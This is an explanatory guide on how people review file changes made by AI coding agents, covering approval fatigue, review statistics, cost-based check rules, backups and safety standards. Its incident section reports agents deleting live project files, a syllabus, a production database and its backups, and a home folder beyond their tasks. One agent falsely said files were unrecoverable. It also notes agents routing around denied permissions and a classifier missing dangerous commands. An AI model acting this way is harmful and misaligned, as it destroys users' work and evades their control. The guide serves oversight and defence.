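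The effort a correction takes also matters. The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If approving a change takes one click and rejecting it means retyping the old row, the reviewer has a reason to approve. A button that restores the old row would remove that reason.

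The benefit of labelling a change as AI-written is less clear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on a laboratory study of 28 developers, who checked code more thoroughly and repaired it better when they knew a model had written it. But the much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues found no support for an effect of labelling. A label also has little effect once nearly every file has one.

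### Prompts that people click through

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

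People call this decline approval fatigue. The exact figures need some caution because Anthropic used them to argue for auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands in place of the user, and because the testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own.

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The gap suggests that users think harder about one substantial decision than about each in a long series of small ones, although most prompts are probably harmless and rightly approved, and people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

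Some people stop reading approval prompts. Failures in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

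In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that better information helps reviewers. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

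| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the best prompt, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

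People shown even the short description refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that Hossain and colleagues' participants knew their job was to approve or deny requests and saw only 12 each, half of them unsafe. An agent's user sees hundreds of harmless prompts for each dangerous one, so Anthropic's setting is closer to ordinary use.

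### When changes outnumber reviewers

A large volume of AI-written work can also lead people to read less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed sets of file changes) that each developer completed with the help of AI.

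From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its initial level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

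Reviewers may not intend to lower their standards. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 44 percent would block an AI-written change, but only 19 percent would block a human one. The two studies covered different people, so they don't prove that anyone said one thing and did another. But a stricter standard takes more time per change, and the reviewers at this company had about half as much time per change as before.

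Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden rise in errors that somebody noticed and that were serious enough to undo, but it is little evidence about errors that nobody noticed. If an agent changes 200.00 to 800.00 and the reviewer misses it, nobody will revert the change until someone else finds the error, which thinner review makes less likely.

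People can also repair an error without reverting the change. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly but that their measures could miss defects, incidents and code that is harder to maintain.

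### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer with limited time should see the differences from the baseline first, with the most worrying ones at the top. Suppose an agent's edit to the expense file contains failures C and D together. A script could turn the keyed comparison and the automatic checks into this page:

```
REMOVED: 1 record
  640  2026-03-02, Taxi, Travel, 24.00

ADDED: none

CHANGED OUTSIDE THE CATEGORY COLUMN: 1 record
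  418  amount: 200.00 -> 800.00

CATEGORY CHANGED: 12 records
  641  Travel -> Entertainment   (Dinner, 86.50)
  ...

CHECKS
  Number of records   1,200 -> 1,199      FAILED
  Total of amounts    576.00 higher       FAILED
  Schema              amount over 500     FAILED
  Other files         no changes          passed
```

The page lists removed records first because they leave no trace in the new file, which makes them the hardest changes to notice. Changes outside the category column come next, since the task didn't call for any. The 12 category changes follow, with the description and amount that a reviewer needs to judge them.

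The page also has to show characters that a reviewer would otherwise miss. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text can disguise a command, so an approval request should print them as codes. A file comparison should do the same, because two different names can look identical.

The page deliberately omits the agent's summary. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that a model can write a calm reason for a dangerous command, and recommends showing the harness's own warning before the agent's words. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they must decide before seeing it. The reviewer can therefore form an initial judgment from the differences, then read the agent's explanation, which may account for an odd change. The user's original instruction should be visible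 from the start.

Comments from a second model should also come after the reviewer's first verdict, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for code. The comments cover only what the model flagged, and a reviewer who reads them first may not look further. The results of a keyed comparison are safer to show early because the comparison covers every record.

A single list becomes too long for a large set of changes. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners on a design that takes reviewers from an overview of all the files to one file and then to a short passage, marking the risk at each step. Of 43 practitioners who watched a demonstration, 63 percent expected it to reduce their effort. Nobody measured whether they would find more errors, and ease of use does not reliably predict that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026)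 tested a display of agents' steps with 12 people. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, participants found errors faster but also had more false confidence.

### Approval before the write or review after it

Approval before a write can prevent irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending confidential data to a stranger, but the user has to judge a result that doesn't exist yet. When the agent edits a file with its file tool, the harness can preview the changed lines. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks such previews among the most informative prompts, but finds that most prompts in use show only a raw command. If the agent edits the expense file with a script, the user sees the code and has to work out what it will do to 1,200 rows.

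Refusing permission may not prevent a change either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected to one command, but not if they objected to the change itself. The paper's participants also saw agents do more than they were asked while staying within the folders they had been given access to. Permission prompts can't catch this because each action is allowed.

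When users review a file after the agent has written it, they check the actual result and make one decision per task. They see all the differences together, including any that no prompt mentioned. But the review can only limit damage that has already happened, and users need a baseline version to restore the file. The review comes too late if, for example, a colleague has already paid an invoice using the wrong version.

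For most file work, a staged copy combines the advantages of both. The agent edits a copy, software runs the checks, and the user reviews the full comparison before the new version replaces the original. The user makes only one decision, before anyone else can use the file. The agent can then prompt the user only for actions that affect anything outside the copy or can't be reversed, so prompts are fewer and each deserves more attention.

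Software has already taken over much of the approval step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, describes a default in which the user approved every command and file change. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used a classifier instead. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An edit that puts a dinner in the wrong category doesn't fit any of these descriptions, so the user still has to review the result.

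### Reviewing a sample

A person can read all 12 changes in the expense task. If the agent had reclassified all 1,200 rows, the reviewer might check only a random sample. What a clean sample proves follows from a short calculation. If a share p of the changes is wrong, the chance that n random changes are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

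(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After the reviewer finds no errors in 60 sampled changes, up to 5 percent of the changes could still be wrong, or 60 rows out of 1,200. The bound is slightly lower when the sample is a noticeable share of all the changes. If the reviewer finds one error among the 60, the upper bound rises to about 8 percent.

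The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If they recognise only a share d, the bound becomes about 3/(n × d):

| Clean samples | Upper bound, reviewer recognises every error | Upper bound, reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Reading 60 rows carefully can give a tighter bound on the error rate than skimming 100. Planting a few known errors in the sample would show roughly what share of errors the reviewer recognises.

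Checking a sample of changes reveals widespread errors but will probably miss a single disastrous one. If one row contains a payment of 80,000 instead of 800, a sample of 60 rows out of 1,200 has only a 5 percent chance of including it. The reviewer should look at every change that could do serious harm, such as all large amounts and all removals, and sample the rest.

The selection has to be random and should happen after the agent has finished. On Linux, `shuf -n 60 changes.txt` picks 60 random changes from a file that lists one per line. Taking the first 60 would miss errors from an agent that became careless later. When an error is likely to affect a whole group, such as every dinner or every refund, it makes sense to also draw a few rows from each group.

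### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that they catch what the first one missed, so they add less when both tend to miss the same errors. Two people who read the same agent's summary before looking at the file can make the same mistake. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may also look less carefully, much as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study stayed near the places the model had flagged.

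Repeating a review with the same model adds little if the model has a blind spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a small set of experiments, had Claude review five functions with one planted bug each. For one function, which used the wrong interpolation method, Claude objected to something else in all five runs and declared the code correct. A later experiment used four reviewing tools, and detection varied with the model family. One of the four, Amazon Q, ran on a Claude model, so buying a second tool from another company doesn't guarantee a different model family.

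Scientific peer review gives a rough comparison between people and models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for a human and an AI and 3.4 percent for two humans. By this measure, a human reviewer's criticisms differ almost as much from an AI's as from another human's. The figures don't show which errors all the reviewers missed.

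In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those 116. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding human review to the classifier raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, partly because the testers caught few overall and partly because they did even worse on the ones the classifier missed.

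Each reviewer should start from the baseline and the new file, and record a verdict before seeing the other's, so that the two reviews stay separate. It also helps if they use different methods. For the expense file, one could read the list of differences while the other compares a sample of rows with the receipts. The second reviewer could find that the guest list contradicts a category that looked reasonable to the first.

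Separate reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 wrong categories, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, the total is 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. If some errors are hard for both reviewers to see, more than one remains.

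## Choosing checks by the cost of failure

An agent can produce hundreds of files in a day, from scratch notes to payroll records. Most of them don't justify even one reviewer, and adding a second roughly doubles the work of review. The user has to decide which checks to run on each file, and that depends mostly on how much harm an undetected error would do.

### What an undetected error costs

The size of the loss is usually the easiest part to estimate. If the agent drops 300 rows from the expense file, someone has to enter them again from the receipts. At two minutes a row and $50 an hour, that costs $500.

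This estimate assumes that the loss is reversible. If nobody kept the receipts or a copy of the file, the rows can't be recovered, and some employees may never get their money.

The cost also depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. A simple formula for the total loss L is:

L = S + g × t

An error costs S + gt, where S is the cost of correcting the file, g is the harm per day and t is the number of days until someone notices. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price that loses a shop $40 a day, and correcting it costs $100. The error costs $180 if someone notices after two days and $3,700 if nobody notices for 90. Delay can also make a loss permanent, because backup services eventually delete old versions.

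L should include everyone's losses, because a user who skips a $20 check saves their own money, but a colleague or a customer may bear the loss from an error. For some harms, such as a wrong dose in a patient's medication list, the price of a check shouldn't determine whether the user runs it.

### When a check pays

Whether a check is worth running depends on six other quantities besides L:

- p is the chance that the file contains a damaging error that earlier checks have missed.
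- d is the detection rate, the share of those errors that this check catches.
- R is the cost of repair if the check catches the error.
- c is the cost of running the check once.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of good files that the check flags.
- h is the cost of handling one false alarm.

Without the check, the expected cost of an error is pL. With the check, the user pays c every time. If there is an error, the user pays R when the check catches it and L when the check misses it. If there is no error, the user sometimes pays h for a false alarm. The expected cost is then:

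c + p × [d × R + (1 − d) × L] + (1 − p) × f × h

The check pays if this is less than pL. Collecting the terms in L and R gives the rule:

p × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − p) × f × h

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average, and the right side is what the check costs on average. Dividing both sides by p × d gives the smallest value of L − R at which the check pays. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

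| Check | p | d | c | f | h | Pays when L − R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, no earlier checks | 1% | 90% | $20 | 5% | $5 | $2,250 |
| Human review after automatic checks | 0.2% | 90% | $20 | 5% | $5 | $11,250 |
| Size check | 1% | 30% | Negligible | 1% | $1 | $3.30 |

For human review with no earlier checks, the right side of the rule is 20 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 5, or about $20.25. Dividing this by 0.01 × 0.9 gives a break-even file value of about $2,250. The size check catches a third as many errors as the reviewer, but it costs so little that it is worth running on files about 680 times less valuable.

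Automatic checks make human review harder to justify. If they cut the chance of a remaining error from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, a reviewer has to read five times as many files to find one error, so the cost of failure that justifies a review also rises fivefold. It still makes sense to run them first, since they can reject a bad file before anyone spends $20 reading it.

But automatic checks lower p only for the errors they can catch. The chance of a wrong category in the expense file may still be 1 percent after every check has passed. The rule works best when applied separately to each kind of error.

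A good list of differences can make review worthwhile for files that wouldn't otherwise justify it. Reading the 12 changed rows of the expense file might take three minutes, which costs $2.50 at $50 an hour, instead of the $20 assumed above. With p at 1 percent for a wrong category and the other inputs unchanged, review is then worthwhile when L − R exceeds about $305.

A detection rate of 90 percent is probably too optimistic for a long or complex file, given that the experienced developers in Tufano and colleagues' study found only half of the planted flaws. The threshold for a $20 review changes as follows:

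| Chance of a remaining error | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $450 | $810 |
| 1% | $2,250 | $4,050 |
| 0.2% | $11,250 | $20,250 |
| 0.05% | $45,000 | $81,000 |

Uncertainty about p matters more than uncertainty about d. If a user doesn't know whether an agent spoils one file in 20 or one in 2,000, the threshold could vary by a factor of 100, whereas using a much worse reviewer would less than double it. The value of d is lower if earlier checks have already caught the most obvious errors.

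### Checks that come too late

The rule depends on L − R, not on L alone. If an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, discovering the deletion a second later does not reduce the loss. R then equals L, so the left side of the rule is zero and no check made afterwards is worth making, however accurate it is.

If the check runs before the deletion, the harness can block it, and R is then the few cents it costs the agent to try again. For losses that nobody can undo, the money should therefore go into checks on a staged copy or a preview of the change.

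### Four levels of file

Few people will work out seven quantities for every file. It is more practical to sort files into levels in advance and attach a fixed set of checks to each:

| Level | Typical files | Checks | What would move a file up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disposable | A scratch note, or a chart that a script can redraw | List of files and sizes before and after the task | Someone starts to rely on it, or it becomes the only record of something |
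| 2. Replaceable | A draft report or a source file with a recent backup | Level 1, plus parsing, a comparison with the baseline and a limit on unexpected changes. A person looks only if a check fails. | The backup stops, an error could go unnoticed for weeks, or other people begin to use the file |
| 3. Costly | The expense file, a price list or a contract | Level 2, plus a staged copy, totals, a keyed comparison where there are records, and a person who reads the differences before the new version replaces the old | Nobody could undo the loss, or it would fall on people who can't check the file themselves |
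| 4. Irreversible or harmful to others | Payroll, a patient's medication list or the only copy of research data | Level 3, plus a backup that someone has tested, two separate reviewers, no write access to the original, and approval for any action outside the staged copy | – |

With the illustrative inputs, the automatic checks at level 2 are worth their cost when a failure would lose a few dollars. The review at level 3 is worth its cost when a failure would lose at least a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, depending on how long the review takes. Level 4 doesn't depend on the calculation, because the losses it covers are permanent or fall on others.

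The expense file belongs at level 3 because the company uses it to repay its employees. The file should move to level 4 if the accounting program starts paying people from it automatically, since the company may not be able to recover a wrong payment. It could move down to level 2 if somebody already reconciles every row with a receipt each month.

The level also has to reflect everything the agent can change. An agent that tidies a scratch note in a folder of contracts can damage the contracts, so the session belongs at level 3. The user can lower the level by giving the agent access only to the note or to a copy of the folder.

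### How backups lower the loss

A backup doesn't detect errors, but it lowers L. Let L₀ be the loss without a backup, q the chance that a usable copy exists when someone needs it, and B the cost of restoring it, including any work done since the copy was new. The expected loss becomes:

L = q × B + (1 − q) × L₀

Suppose a file would cost $20,000 to replace, restoring it from backup costs $100, and the backup works 95 percent of the time. The backup reduces the expected loss, L, from $20,000 to $1,095. After automatic checks, a $20 review would be worthwhile if L were $20,000, but it isn't at $1,095. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 5 percent chance that the backup fails. Raising the backup's reliability to 99 percent, for example by test restores, would reduce L to $299.

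In September 2026, a developer lost a large project to Claude Code and had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The developer described the loss in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and other press reports relied on that post. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to make its repairs on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well.

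The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and erased files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old mirror. The developer attributed the other 48,218 to the live project and said those files had disappeared within 103 seconds. Nobody has independently confirmed these numbers.

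The script also damaged the project's local Git history. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. In the formula, q has to be the chance that the copy survives the same accident that hits the file. In this accident, q was zero for the local history, but a recent copy on another server would probably have survived.

The agent immediately and honestly told the developer that it had broken something, but the files were already gone, so the prompt report didn't reduce the loss. A preview of the deletions would have helped, because it would have listed 55,550 files, more than seven times the number in the old mirror, many of them with live counterparts at their resolved paths. The ten successful jobs were also weak evidence of safety. By the formula for clean samples, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to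 26 percent.

That November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message in which Claude admitted to deleting his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and his notes from a 2023 class. Claude had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the lecture notes. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces Baude's X post about the incident and a Polish translation of Claude's message.

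PC Format translates the message as stating that the files can't be restored. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that Claude also suggested trying Dropbox, and that Baude recovered all his files there. An agent's report that a file is permanently lost is thus no more reliable than its report that a write succeeded, and the user should look for other copies regardless. The current syllabus was also unrelated to the page numbers in old notes, so a user who had rated the task by the notes alone would have set the level too low.

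In both cases, the agent deleted important files during a routine job and promptly admitted it. The outcomes differed because Baude's files had copies that the deletion didn't reach. A synchronised folder doesn't guarantee such copies, since the service normally deletes the cloud version too. Users can usually recover their files because these services keep deleted files and older versions for a limited time. About Claude AI's podcast episode *Fifteen Years in a Single Command* describes a family who used iCloud to recover photos that an agent had deleted, with only days to spare. If a file is opened at most once a year, a service that keeps deleted files for a month offers little protection, unless a comparison after each session reveals the loss in time.

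The agent's credentials matter as much as the backup's location. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder's X post copied to a FreeBSD forum, describes how a Cursor agent deleted a company's production database. The same request to the hosting provider deleted all the backups of that storage volume, all within nine seconds. The backups were on someone else's servers, but the agent had a key that could erase them. A safe backup needs an account that the agent can't use, preferably one that keeps old versions even if someone asks to delete them.

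Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should also make the backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it.

No backup can retrieve a confidential file that the agent has sent to a stranger or money that the company has paid to the wrong person. A backup also helps less with an error that someone discovers after two months, because restoring the old version would discard two months of good work. The user then has to find and repair the damaged rows individually, so B is much higher than $100.

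### Measuring the detection rate with planted faults

The detection rate is easier to measure than the chance of an error, because the user can create the errors. For the expense file, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take an edited file that a person has checked in full, and make 100 copies.
2. Put one known error into each of 50 copies. Some lose a block of rows, some lose a single row, and others get a changed digit or two swapped amounts.
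3. Run the check on all 100 copies in random order, without giving the checker the list of errors.
4. Divide the number of spoiled copies that the check flags by 50 to get d. Do the same with the good copies to get f.

The result depends on the mix of errors. If a share w of real errors is of one kind and the check catches a share d of that kind, the overall rate is the sum over all kinds:

d = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …

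A size check with a loose threshold catches large losses of content and little else. If large losses make up 30 percent of the damaging errors, as in the worked example, the check's detection rate, d, is about 30 percent. If a newer model rarely drops content and large losses make up only 10 percent, d falls to 10 percent and the minimum failure cost that justifies the check rises from $3.30 to $9.90. The check is still well worth running, but it leaves many more errors for the other checks to find. The user should therefore measure d again after switching to a new model.

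Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) used planted faults to test the software that grades their agents in *EnvOS*. EnvOS creates office tasks in which information changes while the agent is working. For example, a clinic may move an appointment after the agent reads the old location. The grading software uses saved records to check whether the change happened when it should have, what the agent received and whether the final booking was right.

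The researchers then deliberately corrupted such records. The designers of one set of 26 worked only from the written rules, and the software accepted none of those records as clean. An outside generator produced another 39 corrupted records. The software caught 25 of them (64 percent), while simple checks of the log caught 4.

These were faults in evaluation records, so the percentages don't apply to file writes. The gap between the two sets is still instructive, because faults derived from a checker's rules probably resemble what the checker already tests for and can make it seem better than it is. Having someone else choose the faults, or collecting them from real incidents, is therefore safer. For a $20 review, a detection rate of 64 percent instead of 100 percent raises the threshold by more than half.

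Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. With 25 of 39 faults caught, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 77 percent. With no misses in 26, the checker could still be missing up to 11 percent of such faults. Estimating d to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 35 planted faults if the true rate is near 90 percent and nearly 100 if it is near 50 percent.

The same method works for human reviewers, with two precautions. The faults should go into copies, so that none ends up in the real file. They should also be planted a few at a time among ordinary reviews, which gives a more realistic figure than a special session because reviewers who know about the test will probably look harder than usual.

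### Official rules that scale checks to risk

Regulated industries make similar choices about software. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, which replaced a September 2025 version, covers the programs that medical device manufacturers use to make devices and run their quality systems. It recommends that manufacturers assess the risk of each use and test more rigorously where the risk warrants it.

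That earlier version distinguished between "high process risk" and "not high process risk", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*. Manufacturers had to document only enough evidence to show that the software suited its intended use, with more evidence for higher risk. Bioprocess Online's *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026) describes the guidance's purpose as concentrating effort on functions whose failure could compromise patient safety. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

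Unlike the cost rule, the FDA's approach defines high risk by harm to patients rather than expense to the manufacturer, so a company can't justify a weak check by saying that someone else would bear the loss. Its two levels are also easier to apply consistently than four, but they give little help with ordinary office files, nearly all of which would fall into the lower level.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a system that rarely has to act may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the range at level 4 is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The standard also requires assessors to be more independent as the stakes rise.

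Engineers who follow the standard start from the risk they can tolerate and work out how reliable the checks must be. For files at the top level, this works better than comparing costs. Suppose an agent edits 1,000 patient records a year and damages ten of them. If the clinic tolerates one undetected error in 100 years, its checks can miss at most one in every 1,000 damaging errors.

That target is very hard to meet. Even two unrelated checks that each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss 1 percent, which is ten times too many. To show that its checks meet the target, the clinic would have to plant about 3,000 faults and catch every one. This calculation borrows the standard's reasoning and wouldn't certify anything, but it suggests that the clinic should reduce the number of dangerous errors that reach the checks. For example, the agent could draft changes to a dose and a clinician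 could enter them.

Official rules on human approval are less specific about files. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it and must know about automation bias. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not list file changes that need approval, and most office work falls outside its high-risk category.

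An organisation therefore has to set its own rule. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions and level 4 files fits both the Act's idea of proportionality and the evidence on approval fatigue.

### Unknown stakes, small losses and disasters

A user often can't tell in advance how much damage a failure would do. The developer who lost 48,000 files had asked for a new test copy, and Baude wanted corrected page numbers. Neither task looked dangerous. Rating a session by what the agent can access avoids much of this problem, because the user usually knows which folders matter even when they can't predict the accident.

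The estimate of L can also be rough. If a loss would be somewhere between $50 and $1,500, a size check is worth running across the whole range, while a $20 review isn't worth it anywhere in that range when p is 1 percent. If the range includes the threshold, the user can average the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a file would probably cost $100 to replace, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is the only copy of something worth $100,000. The expected loss is $5,095, so even that 5 percent chance is enough to justify the review. If the user can't estimate the probabilities even roughly, the best response is to make a copy, which limits the loss whatever the file is worth.

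Small losses add up over many edits, but a high volume of edits doesn't by itself justify a $20 review of each one, because the total cost of review also grows with volume. If an agent makes 10,000 edits a year, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 loss, its owner loses $1,000 a year on average, while reviewing every edit would cost $200,000.

The number of edits does matter when a check has a fixed cost. Suppose a comparison script costs $200 to write and catches 95 percent of these errors, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and each false alarm costs $1 to handle. If repair is almost free, the script saves about 8.5 cents per edit and pays for itself after about 2,350 edits. Users can also review a random sample of edits occasionally to see whether small errors are more common than they assumed.

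Small losses also tend to occur together. A script that misreads a date format may spoil every file in a folder, and the Python command in the Antigravity case emptied about 54 source files at once. In such cases, L is the loss for the whole batch. An error that costs $10 per file costs $10,000 across 1,000 files, which can justify checking the script carefully before it runs.

The most serious objection concerns rare disasters. Suppose an error has a one in 100,000 chance of costing $1 million. The expected loss is $10, so a $20 review doesn't pay even if the reviewer catches everything. A large company that takes thousands of such risks can reasonably skip the review, but a small firm that would be bankrupted by a single $1 million loss can't average it over many attempts.

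Economists often allow for this by assuming that the value of wealth to its owner grows with the logarithm of the amount. If the probability of loss is small, losing L from wealth W then counts as losing W × ln(W / (W − L)). Losing half of one's wealth counts as 1.4 times the sum lost, and losing 90 percent counts as 2.6 times. If $1 million is 90 percent of the firm's wealth, the $10 expected loss counts as about $26. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would prevent about $23 of that, so the $20 review narrowly pays for itself.

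That modest adjustment matters less than the uncertainty about p. Nobody can know from experience that an agent destroys a file once in 100,000 edits. After 1,000 edits without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, the expected loss on $1 million is $3,000, so the review is worthwhile. When a loss would be ruinous, the user should therefore use the highest plausible value of p in the rule instead of the best guess. Keeping the original read-only and having the agent edit a copy is safer still, because it protects the original from a bad edit whatever the value of p.
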